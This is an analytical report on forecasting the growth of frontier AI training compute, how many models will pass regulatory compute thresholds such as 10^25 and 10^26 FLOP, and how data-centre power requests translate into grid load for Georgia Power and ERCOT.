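The newest records fall short of this trend. Epoch estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Over the 14 months from that release to Astra's, estimated compute grew by only 1.9x, or 1.7x a year. Growth of 5x a year would have produced a run of about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, 3.4 times the estimate for Astra, and even 4x a year would have produced one of 2.5 × 10^27.

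Estimation error alone could explain the gap. Suppose the two estimates have independent errors, each with a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way. The 90% interval for their ratio is then a factor of 4.7 either way. If true growth were 5x a year, a shortfall at least this large would still appear about 10% of the time, or 27% of the time if each estimate's interval were a factor of 10.

Starting from Grok 4 also exaggerates the gap. Epoch fits its trend to the five largest models at each point in time, and a record-setting model usually lies above that trend. If the trend passed through 2.5 × 10^26 in July 2025 (an illustrative figure), growth of 5x a year would have taken it to 1.6 × 10^27 by September 2026, only 1.7 times the Astra estimate. Astra is a record too, which cancels some of this bias, but Grok 4 was probably further above the trend. In Transformer's *Where have the really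 big AI models gone?*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University says xAI tried to "brute force their way to a result".

A comparison over a longer period is more informative. According to Transformer, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The table uses the same method for both models.

| Part | GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra | Growth a year |
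|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 | 100,000 | 1.5x |
| Peak FLOP per second, each chip | 3.1 × 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 1.8x |
| Utilisation (assumed) | 35% | 35% | none |
| Duration | 95 days | 100 days (assumed) | almost none |
| Training compute | 2.2 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^26 | 2.8x |

If the assumed utilisation is wrong by the same factor for both models, the error cancels out of the growth rate. A 180-day run for Astra would raise the growth estimate to 3.3x a year. GPT-4 was also unusually large for its time, but even if it was a factor of three above the trend line, growth from the line to Astra was only 3.8x a year. Growth of 3x to 4x a year therefore seems to describe recent years better than 5x, although two pairs of models are too few to be sure.

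### Limits on training duration

A developer cannot keep lengthening its runs, because a long run ties it to the chips and methods available at the start. Suppose a company has a fixed release date and starts training T years before it. The number of operations rises in proportion to T. But if chips and algorithms together improve at a rate r (in logarithms), starting T years early makes each dollar of computing worth only e^(−rT) as much as it would be on the release date. The value of the run is then proportional to

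T × e^(−rT)

which is greatest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI takes algorithms to improve 3x a year, meaning that the same result needs a third of the compute, and chips to improve 1.35x a year in performance per dollar. This gives r = ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40, and a best duration of 0.71 years. That is Epoch's median limit of 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep lengthening by 1.4x a year, they will reach it around May 2027, but the interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

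The limit depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later estimated this rate at about 6x a year, which shortens the limit given by the formula to 5.7 months. If Astra's pre-training really took about six months, longer runs may add little to further growth in training compute.

The formula also implies that a developer gains little from the last few months of a long run. With Epoch's original figures, a run of 8.6 months performs 2.6 times as many operations as a run of 100 days, but is worth only 1.4 times as much. Legal thresholds count operations, so a company could stay below one by shortening its run and lose much less than the drop in compute suggests.

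### Chips, spending and power at one site

Training compute also equals spending multiplied by the computing each dollar buys. According to Epoch AI, the cost of frontier runs has grown 3.5x a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Together these imply that compute grows 5.2x a year, close to the 5x trend, with spending contributing about three-quarters of the growth on a log scale. Chip performance per dollar improves in spurts. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over, so one year's growth is a poor estimate of the underlying rate.

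Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If spending grows 3.5x a year from there, a record run would cost $21 billion in mid-2028 and about $260 billion in mid-2030. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that the whole industry's capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and five of them were on track, by the third quarter of 2026, to spend more than their operations brought in, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

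Money is probably not the immediate constraint, however. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending has been growing 4x a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In a separate case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first constraint on growth.

A large run also needs a site to house its chips. The record for power at a single data centre has grown 2.3x a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months. Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster, at 3.3x a year, because newer chips perform more operations per watt. The estimate for computing capacity is uncertain, and ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year when Epoch AI randomly varied the estimated size and opening date of each site.

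*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that over a longer period, from 2019 to 2025, the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled only every nine months, or grew 2.5x a year. Their power needs doubled every year. If that continued, the largest in 2030 would need 9 GW, according to Epoch AI. That is nearly five times the capacity of all OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025.

A 100-day training run of 10^27 FLOP needs the equivalent of about 330,000 H100 chips, assuming 35% utilisation and 16-bit speeds. A run of 10^28 FLOP in the same time needs 3.3 million. The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million and could complete a 10^28 run in about 220 days if its owner used it for nothing else. Epoch AI doesn't expect a much larger site until the second half of 2027. It expects two sites with the equivalent of more than 3 million H100s each around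 the end of that year.

Plans for individual sites can change considerably. In December 2025, Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site to manage over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, about eleven times as many as the largest site could at the time. By June 2026, Epoch no longer listed the site among future record holders. Companies can also link several sites to exceed the limits of one, though this is still uncommon.

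### The share of world compute

The leading AI companies have been able to outgrow the world's supply of chips because they started with a small share of it. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI added up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s. The world was operating about 16 million, so the five companies used around 38%. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 18%. (If chips take six months to go into service, rather than the three that Epoch assumed, the world total falls to 12 million and the five companies' share rises to about half.)

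OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. If sales of new computing power keep growing 2.5x a year, the total in use will eventually grow at about the same rate. A company growing faster than that must take a larger share every year. The time until its share reaches a maximum follows from the formula for a moving limit:

time = ln(maximum share / present share) / (ln company growth − ln world growth)

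If OpenAI and Anthropic both grow 4x a year and the world grows 2.5x, their combined share rises from 18% to 50% in 2.2 years, which is early 2028. The 50% maximum for their share is a judgement, based on the needs of Google, Meta and everyone else who uses AI chips. With a maximum of 80%, they would reach it only a year later. Epoch AI gives a slower example, in which two companies with 20% of the total grow 4x a year while the world grows 3x, and reach about 80% within five years.

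Once the companies' share of total compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as total supply. For it to keep growing 4x a year, the industry's capital spending would have to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Compute would still grow without that acceleration, and even flat spending would keep adding chips for years.

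A company can also devote more of its own chips to one run. Astra's 100,000 chips were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 15% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. That year, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference (running finished models for users). Raising the largest run's share from 15% to 30% would double its size once, but would leave fewer chips for experiments and customers.

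### A pause in scaling or a lasting change

In 2025 the largest training runs seemed to be losing importance, but Epoch AI argued that September that the change was temporary. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and most leading models had used less than three times as much as GPT-4. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the work that follows it. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training much more productive. In Epoch's rough illustration, these methods let a developer match the performance of a $200 million pre-training run with a $20 million one, spending $2 million on post-training in both cases.

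Such savings could not continue for long, because post-training compute was growing by as much as 10x every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months, and further growth would then require more total compute. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

A shortage of chips also helps explain the pause. Epoch's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000. Transformer reports that such a run would probably have occupied half the company's chips for three months. Josh You did not expect one until 2027.

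Epoch's prediction about GPT-6 appears to have been right. Astra has the highest training compute estimate on record, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI also plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what comes next.

The opposing case is that better algorithms have made larger runs less necessary. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress to algorithms. If algorithmic progress is 6x a year, and shares are measured in logarithms without counting spending on data, this implies that training compute grows by 1.6x to 3.3x a year, well below Epoch's trend. Anthropic's disclosure that some models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP also supports this case.

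The disagreement is about how developers respond to gains in efficiency. If efficiency rises sixfold, a company that wants a fixed level of ability can use a sixth of the compute. But a company trying to beat rivals with similar methods has a reason to use every chip it can get, since each operation now achieves more. The rapid growth in spending on compute fits this competitive behavior better. However, companies also use the new chips to serve users and run experiments, so a company's total compute can quadruple while its largest run grows slowly.

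Astra is good evidence that developers have not given up on larger runs, but not that growth has returned to 5x a year. OpenAI's next large model will be a better test, because under the same assumptions, 400,000 chips of the same kind would give a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. If the company's capacity quadruples and its largest run stays near 10^27, the case for a lasting change will be much stronger.

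### A two-phase forecast

No compute threshold now in force is as high as 10^27 FLOP, but raising the American ones tenfold would bring them to that level. The limits described above suggest a forecast with two growth rates. The largest run grows 4x a year until the end of 2027, in line with OpenAI's recent growth in total compute and assuming that runs don't get longer. It then grows 2.5x a year, in line with the supply of new chips. The table starts from 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2026 and compares this forecast with three constant growth rates. The weights are illustrative.

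| Growth of the largest run | Reaches 10^27 | Reaches 10^28 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year, Epoch's trend | September 2026 | February 2028 | 15% |
| 4x a year, then 2.5x from 2028 | September 2026 | July 2028 | 45% |
| 2.5x a year | September 2026 | April 2029 | 25% |
| 1.7x a year, the rate since Grok 4 | October 2026 | end of 2030 | 15% |

The dates for 10^27 are misleading because they come from a smooth curve, which passes that level within weeks of Astra's release. The actual record rises only when someone completes a larger run, and on 2 December 2026 Our World in Data still listed Astra's estimate as the highest. The chance that Astra itself crossed 10^27 is a little under even. If it did not, the next record run probably will, most likely in 2027. If that run used 400,000 of the same chips, it would pass 10^27 on its 34th day.

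The weights imply a 60% chance that the largest training run will cross 10^28 by the end of 2028, before allowing for errors in the starting value. Compared with 4x growth throughout, the slower second phase delays this crossing by only about two months. The slowdown matters much more for 10^29, which the two-phase forecast reaches in early 2031 and the 5x trend reaches in mid-2029.

The parts also provide a check on the July 2028 date. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 GW by the end of the year, power will have grown 6.3x in two years. Computing per watt at the largest sites has improved about 1.4x a year. If that continues, OpenAI will have the equivalent of roughly 23 million H100s. A run that uses 15% of them for 100 days, again at 35% utilisation, comes to about 10^28 FLOP. It could start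 in early 2028 and finish that spring, and the model could be released around the middle of the year.

A threefold error in the Astra estimate would move the date more than the choice between the first two rows does. The two-phase forecast reaches 10^28 in October 2029 if the true figure is a third of Epoch's, and in August 2027 if it is three times Epoch's. The August 2027 date is hard to reconcile with the construction schedule. A developer would need all of Colossus 2 from January 2027 until then, or for about half that time if it trained in 8-bit arithmetic, but SpaceXAI already rents part of that site to Anthropic.

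## Forecasting how many models will pass a compute threshold

A forecast of the largest training run predicts when a model will first cross a threshold, but regulators also have to plan for the models that follow. For each new model above 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission has to process a notification, check safety measures, and possibly resolve a dispute over whether the model belongs in the category. Counts also matter when legislators choose a threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP for large developers because the higher threshold can miss capable models, IT之家 reports. The extra work this would create depends on how many models fall between the two thresholds.

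### Why the count accelerates

The training compute of models released in a year ranges from that of the largest run down to amounts thousands of times smaller. If the distribution keeps the same shape as the largest runs grow, all of it shifts upwards, and a fixed threshold falls further below the largest run each year. Medium-sized models outnumber very large ones, so each step down from the largest run adds more models than the last.

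Suppose developers release 40 models a year (all figures in this example are illustrative). Four use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, eight use between a hundredth and a tenth, twelve use between a thousandth and a hundredth, and the other sixteen use less. Within each band, the models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The largest run starts at the threshold and grows 3.2x a year, or about tenfold every two years.

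| Year | Largest run, as a multiple of the threshold | New models above the threshold | Total so far | Total if releases also grow 18% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 32 | 8 | 14 | 21 |
| 4 | 100 | 12 | 26 | 44 |
| 5 | 320 | 18 | 44 | 86 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 24 | 68 | 150 |

A regulator that hired enough staff for the first year's two models would face 24 in the sixth year, even if the number of releases per year did not grow. The total stops accelerating once all 40 models released each year are above the threshold. It then rises by 40 a year unless developers release more models.

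The count also depends heavily on how fast the largest run grows. If the largest run grew only 1.8x a year, half the speed on a logarithmic scale, the six-year total would be 24 instead of 68.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, work from the top down. They start with all the compute that AI uses and divide it until they reach individual models:

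1. Total AI compute grows 4.1x a year.
2. Training takes 30% to 40% of the total, and the rest goes to other uses such as running finished models.
3. The largest model takes a certain share of the training compute, which fixes the top of the distribution.
4. A parameter called the allocation gradient determines how training compute is divided among models of different sizes.
5. The calculation runs 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the spread of the results gives a 90% interval.

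The fourth step has a large effect on the count. Suppose models trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP receive a total of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year and average 3 × 10^26 each. That is enough compute to train four models. If the average were 3 × 10^25 FLOP, one order of magnitude lower, the same compute would train forty.

The growth rate in the first step is a judgement. Kumar and Manning took a weighted average of two candidates, 3.4x and 6.3x a year, giving the lower one three times the weight, which yields 0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 = 4.1. The 3.4x is Dean's (2025) figure for the leading AI company, not the whole industry, and comes from *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25x a year and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5x, which multiply to 3.4x.

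Using 2.25x instead of 3.4x lowers the weighted average to 3.3x a year and cuts total compute after four years by a factor of 2.6. Epoch later estimated that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, which is closer to this lower average.

| 90% interval for the number of models | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 51 to 119 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 12 to 38 | 45 to 148 |

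At the end of 2026, the lower threshold covers three to four times as many models as the higher one. That roughly measures what Anthropic's proposal would add, although a law that applies only to large developers would cover fewer models. By the end of 2028, the lower threshold covers only about twice as many, because more models have passed both thresholds.

### Epoch's forecast

Epoch AI published its own projection a month later, in May 2025. It first estimates the size of the largest training run, then places other models relative to it. The estimate for the largest run uses three inputs, which are the cost of its computing cluster, the hardware's performance per dollar, and the duration of training. The projection's other three inputs are the number of notable models released each year, the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical distribution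 of compute across models.

The estimate for the largest run starts with a cluster that cost about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025. At $36,000 per H100, the middle of Epoch AI's range for the cost including servers and networking, that buys about 83,000 chips. Running them for 100 days at 40% utilisation gives 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. In the median scenario, the largest run's compute then grows 4.6x a year.

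To get from the compute of the largest run to a number of models, Epoch AI expressed the compute of each model released from 2010 to 2024 as a fraction of the largest run. It adjusted the distribution of these fractions to contain the chosen number of models near the top, drew each future year's models from it at random, and counted those above the threshold. Models built on the same training run count as one, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which is a further-trained version of V3.

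| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

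In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their investment. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon. The range from 10 to 80 models therefore reflects different assumptions and has no stated probability. Epoch AI gives an 80% interval within each scenario, but it covers only the inputs that do not differ between scenarios. The scenarios are partly expert judgement, because Epoch AI also asked 13 of its staff for forecasts to set the investment path and the number of models near the top.

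Epoch AI varied one input at a time to see which mattered most. At first, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP depends heavily on how many models are close in size to the largest run. By 2030 that input hardly matters, because the largest run is far above the threshold and most models that pass the threshold are medium-sized. The distribution of model sizes matters throughout. Using the distribution from 2010 instead of 2017 changes the count by up to a factor of two, more than refining the estimates of chip performance or training time would.

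### The check on power demand

Epoch AI also compared the electricity that all the projected models would need with the electricity likely to be available. To estimate the need, it added up the compute of all the models in a year, calculated how many of the latest chips would be needed if they ran all year, and multiplied by the power each chip draws. In the median scenario, all the runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest one, so checking only the largest run would have missed most of the demand.

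Epoch AI lowered its investment paths because the first version of its forecast implied too much power demand in 2030. In that version, the largest cluster cost about 1.5 times as much as the table shows for the median scenario, and twice as much for the aggressive one. With the lower paths, training needs around 50 GW in the median scenario. Projections for all AI use worldwide in 2030 centre on about 100 GW, which leaves half for running models and for research.

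The aggressive scenario still requires 700 GW, about the highest published estimate of total AI power demand that Epoch AI found. Nearly all of that power would have to go to training. The hardware would cost up to $13 trillion, almost half of annual US economic output. Epoch AI calls this scenario plausible but unlikely, and a regulator should probably treat 528 models as an outer bound.

Even these power figures are somewhat low, because some developers will use older chips that need more electricity for the same work. But a power shortage would reduce the number of models above 10^26 FLOP less than it would reduce the number above higher thresholds. The first model above 10^28 FLOP appears in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median one and 2029 in the conservative one.

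### Comparison with the models released so far

Epoch AI's latest list of models above 10^25 FLOP dates from around mid-2025. It contains 33 models, and 22 more might belong on it. The oldest, GPT-4, came out in March 2023, so the list had grown by an average of 1.2 models a month. At that pace the total would reach about 55 by the end of 2026, just inside Kumar and Manning's range of 51 to 119. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, which suggests that the pace has increased. A faster pace would put the total further inside the range.

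The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP look too high. Only two models on Epoch AI's list have estimates above that level, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra have since passed it too. Reaching even the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range by the end of 2026 would take ten new models in the 18 months after the list, and reaching Epoch AI's median would take 28.

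Slower growth in the largest training runs is one likely reason for a shortfall in the number of models. Growth of 4.6x a year from Epoch AI's starting point would lead to a run of about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, four times the estimate for Astra. Under the illustrative distribution used earlier, nearly nine new models a year would exceed 10^26 FLOP if the largest run were that size, compared with about four if it were the size of Astra.

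The comparison is uncertain because eight of the 33 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute estimate. Epoch AI included them because of their performance and the hardware their developers had. Filtering the database by training compute returns only the other 25, though some of the eight may also have passed 10^26 FLOP.

Missing compute estimates affect the long-run projections less. In 2023, 44 of the 70 notable models built on new training runs had a compute estimate, but the total number of such models has been growing more slowly than the number with estimates. Extending both trends to 2030 gives 155 and 140 models a year, a difference that Epoch AI considers small compared with the gap between its scenarios.

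Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP has the opposite effect, since it suggests that outsiders have been counting some models that never crossed the threshold. It doesn't cover Claude Opus 4, which came out in 2025, but it makes that speculative estimate look doubtful. In the discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below 10^26 FLOP and that Opus 5.5 was probably above it. An outsider who assumed that every leading Claude model was above the threshold would have counted several models too many for 2026.

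The count above 10^25 FLOP is less sensitive to this kind of error. If every estimate that Epoch AI labels low-precision or speculative were twice the true figure, five of the 33 models would fall below the threshold. Four other models have estimates just as close to the threshold, but those estimates are based on better evidence, such as a published parameter count and dataset size.

Random errors inflate a count as well, even when they are as likely to be too low as too high. There are more models just below a threshold than just above it, so more of them cross upwards by mistake than downwards. If the number of models above a level triples each time the level falls tenfold, and the errors are log-normal, the count is too high by a factor of

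e^((σ × ln 3)² / 2)

where σ is the standard deviation of one estimate in orders of magnitude. For estimates that are good to within a factor of 10, σ is 0.61 and the count is about 25% too high. For estimates within a factor of 3, the excess is only 5%. A forecaster can reduce this bias by fitting the distribution of true sizes and its measurement error together, instead of counting the estimates above the line.

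The count also depends on the rule for what counts as one model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1 and o3 are probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the European Commission would count one model where the list has three. The 33 models come from 12 developers, and 19 of the models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If a regulator supervises companies instead of models, its workload will grow more slowly than either forecast implies.

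A later comparison could also be less reliable because Epoch AI's cost test for notable models rises with the most expensive run. If each operation costs the same, the test's 1% cutoff is now 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, based on the estimate for Astra. Once a run passes 10^27 FLOP, a model just above the European threshold may no longer meet the cost test, and the count of notable models could fall below the number the law covers.

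### Tests against earlier years

Kumar and Manning checked their method by retrodiction, which means using it to reproduce counts that are already known. All the observed counts for 2020 to 2023 fell inside the intervals. However, they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the years they tested, so the result shows that the method can describe the recent past, which is much easier than forecasting.

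The evidence is also weaker because no model on Epoch's list is older than GPT-4, so counts for 2020 to 2022 can test the method only at levels below today's legal thresholds. In addition, about one count in ten should fall outside true 90% intervals, yet none did. With 16 independent counts, for instance, the chance that all would fall inside is 0.9^16, or 19%. The perfect score may mean that the intervals are too wide, or simply that the data used to build the model included the counts.

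In a more demanding test, Epoch AI fitted a simplified version of its forecasting model to data up to 2022 and predicted how many AI models would appear above four high compute levels in 2024. The predictions missed by five models on average, and by 8.5 when the data stopped at 2019. Both predictions were for 2024 only. The test also provides little evidence about the separate assumptions on investment, hardware and duration, because the simplified version extended the trend in training compute directly.

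An error of five models matters much less in a forecast of 235 than in a forecast of the handful of models near the frontier in any one year. For thresholds close to the largest training run, a regulator would do better to list the likely developers and ask each about its plans.

### Thresholds tied to the largest run

A frontier-connected threshold avoids the acceleration because it rises with the largest run. One version covers every model within an order of magnitude of the largest run to date. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, this version captures 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no trend. In the illustrative distribution, it would capture four models every year, however large the runs became.

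Epoch AI's model includes a similar count, the number of notable models trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. In the median scenario, this count grows by 11% a year and reaches 11 models in 2030, which implies roughly six to nine a year between 2025 and 2028. That is about half of Kumar and Manning's figure. The count stays fairly stable in both forecasts, but they differ too much for a regulator to know whether to hire for seven models a year or fifteen.

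Such a threshold can move suddenly. While Grok 4 held the record at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold one order of magnitude below the record was at about 5 × 10^25. Astra's release in September 2026 raised it to 9.4 × 10^25, nearly the same as the fixed threshold in California and New York. A developer's planned run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP would have been above the threshold in August and below it in September because a competitor released a larger model.

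The threshold would also be uncertain, because companies keep the compute of their largest runs secret. If the estimate for Astra is accurate to within a factor of 3, the threshold could be from 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator would need the leading developers to report their totals, and the threshold it then had to publish would reveal the size of the largest run.

A deeper objection, which Kumar and Manning acknowledge, is that risk may depend on a model's absolute capabilities. A model that could help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer when another company trains a larger one. Better algorithms make the problem worse. Suppose the largest run grows 4x a year, and algorithms improve 6x a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated. Because the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, a model just below next year's threshold would have the equivalent of about 2.4 times the compute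 of today's largest run. It would be exempt, yet could be more capable than today's largest model. With growth of 2.5x and algorithmic progress of 3x, it would still have the equivalent of about three-quarters of today's largest run.

A fixed threshold has a milder version of the same problem. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that training methods introduced in 2026 are about three times as efficient. If so, a developer could now match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 FLOP, and any further efficiency gain would put an equally capable model below the American threshold. To keep covering the same abilities, a compute threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve, and the number of models above it would then grow even faster than in the forecasts.

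The argument for a frontier-connected threshold is that new dangers tend to appear first in the most advanced models, and that a small team can examine fifteen models a year more thoroughly than a hundred. This argument is strongest where society can adapt, for instance by using last year's best models to find and fix the software flaws that this year's models might exploit. For dangers without an effective defence, a fixed threshold is safer, even though it creates a growing workload. A law could also use both, requiring basic reporting above a fixed level and detailed evaluation only near the frontier.

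Compute is becoming a weaker guide to a model's ability. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on methods such as distillation and synthetic data, which rules often don't count. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set themselves limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that this loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. Forecasting how many models would pass such a limit would also require loss figures from every developer, and companies rarely share them.

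## Forecasting data-centre load against grid capacity

Outsiders have to estimate the size of most training runs, but a utility has a list of the data centres that developers want to connect, with a requested load and an opening date for each. The requests add up to far more power than the grid could serve. To forecast when load will reach capacity, a planner has to estimate how much of the requested power customers will draw, and in which year.

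### Why requests cannot be added up

Georgia Power files an unusually detailed list with its state regulator every quarter. The table comes from the company's *Q1 2026 Large Load Economic Development Report* (2026), which covers the period to the end of March.

| Large loads on Georgia Power's list | GW |
|---|---|
| All projects, by the mid-2030s | 73.1 |
| Projects whose customers have signed a contract or a formal request for service | 12.4 |
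| Committed projects that have broken ground | 8.5 |
| Load that committed customers plan for 2026 | 1.9 |

Requests to Georgia Power for 2032 alone come to more than 68 GW, about four times the highest load the utility has ever served, according to *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, an analysis by the American energy nonprofit RMI. More than 60 GW of this is still in "technical review", a stage at which the developer has no binding commitment and may be negotiating with other utilities. By comparison, Georgia Power's parent company has a little over 1.2 GW of data-centre load already running on its whole system, Utility Dive reports.

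Some requests are duplicates. A developer that needs one 500 MW site may apply to four utilities, which adds 2 GW to their combined queues. Developers generally don't tell a utility about their other sites, so a utility can't remove the duplicates from its own list.

Early-stage projects also change a lot. In the first quarter of 2026, 12.6 GW of large projects joined Georgia Power's list and 2.9 GW left it. One developer cut its request from 1,400 MW to 200 MW. Opening dates moved one or two years later for seven projects and three to 18 months earlier for eleven.

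A data centre that opens on time still takes years to reach full load. Georgia Power's largest committed customer first took service in spring 2024. It plans to draw 768 MW in 2026 and won't reach its full 1,429 MW until 2029. Many customers never draw all the power they request, because they ask for enough to run every machine at once, with some to spare.

### From requested load to expected peak

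A planner can make these corrections one at a time:

expected peak load = requested load × chance of completion × share of the request used × share of the ramp completed × coincidence

The ramp is the period over which a new site fills with equipment. Coincidence is the site's load in the hour when the whole system peaks, divided by the site's own peak load. The materialisation rate is the product of the first two factors after the requested load.

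Suppose a utility has 10 GW of requests, all with an opening date of January 2028, and wants to forecast the peak in July 2030. The completion and coincidence percentages are illustrative, but the other assumptions are close to those grid operators use.

| Step | Assumption | Load left |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | | 10 GW |
| Remove duplicates | 2 GW are second applications for the same projects | 8 GW |
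| Screen by commitment | 90% of 2 GW under contract, 40% of 2 GW in paid studies and 10% of 4 GW of enquiries reach completion | 3.0 GW |
| Adjust for use | sites draw 70% of what they requested | 2.1 GW |
| Delay and ramp | sites open 220 days late and are 23 months into a 36-month ramp | 1.34 GW |
| Coincidence | 95% | 1.27 GW |

The 10 GW of requests add about 1.3 GW to the peak in 2030 and about 2 GW by 2032, when the ramps are complete. The materialisation rate is 21%, but comparing the 2030 meter readings with the requests would give only 13%, because the delay and the ramp postpone some of the load until after 2030.

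The coincidence factor is close to 1 because data centres run day and night. PJM Interconnection operates the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. In January, PJM (2026) forecast that between 2026 and 2036 its summer peak would grow by 65.7 GW and its annual energy use by 581,554 GWh, which is a 66.4 GW increase in average load. Average load therefore grows slightly more than the peak, as it would if nearly all the new load were constant.

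### ERCOT's measured rates

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has compared requests with what customers later drew. Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, a presentation to ERCOT's board, give three results:

- New large loads with planned opening dates from 2022 to 2024 opened about 220 days late on average.
- Data centres with opening dates in those years drew 49.8% of the load they had requested.
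- Of the load that rested on "officer letters" and was due in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025.

An officer letter is a statement by an executive of the local utility that a load is coming, even if the customer has not signed an agreement. Rule changes that followed a 2023 state law require ERCOT to accept these letters as evidence when it plans transmission lines. In their 2025 submissions, utilities used the letters to support 55 GW of additional data-centre load for 2030.

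ERCOT turned the measurements into three adjustments. It delays every new large load by 180 days, counts data centres at 49.8% of their request, and then counts loads with only an officer letter at 55.4% of what is left. ERCOT's *Long term Load Forecast* (2025) confirms that the two cuts apply one after the other. A 1,000 MW data centre with a contract therefore counts as 498 MW, and one with only an officer letter as 276 MW. At the officer-letter rate, the 55 GW counts as about 15 GW.

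The adjustments may cut officer-letter loads too much. If the loads' planned dates were spread evenly over 2024 and every one opened 220 days late, only about half would have been running by February 2025, even if developers eventually completed them all. Delay alone could explain most of the 55.4% figure, and ERCOT already adjusts for delay separately. Some data centres that opened in 2024 were also probably still filling up when ERCOT measured them, so their final draw may exceed 49.8% of the request. But the newest requests may be more speculative than those of 2022 to 2024, which would make the historical rates too high.

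The utilities' submissions added up to a peak of 208 GW in 2030, which ERCOT adjusted down to 138 GW, according to Utility Dive. The consultancy Ascend estimated 120 GW. The unadjusted figures also implied a peak of 94 GW in 2025, but in October of that year ERCOT's record was still the 85.5 GW set in August 2023.

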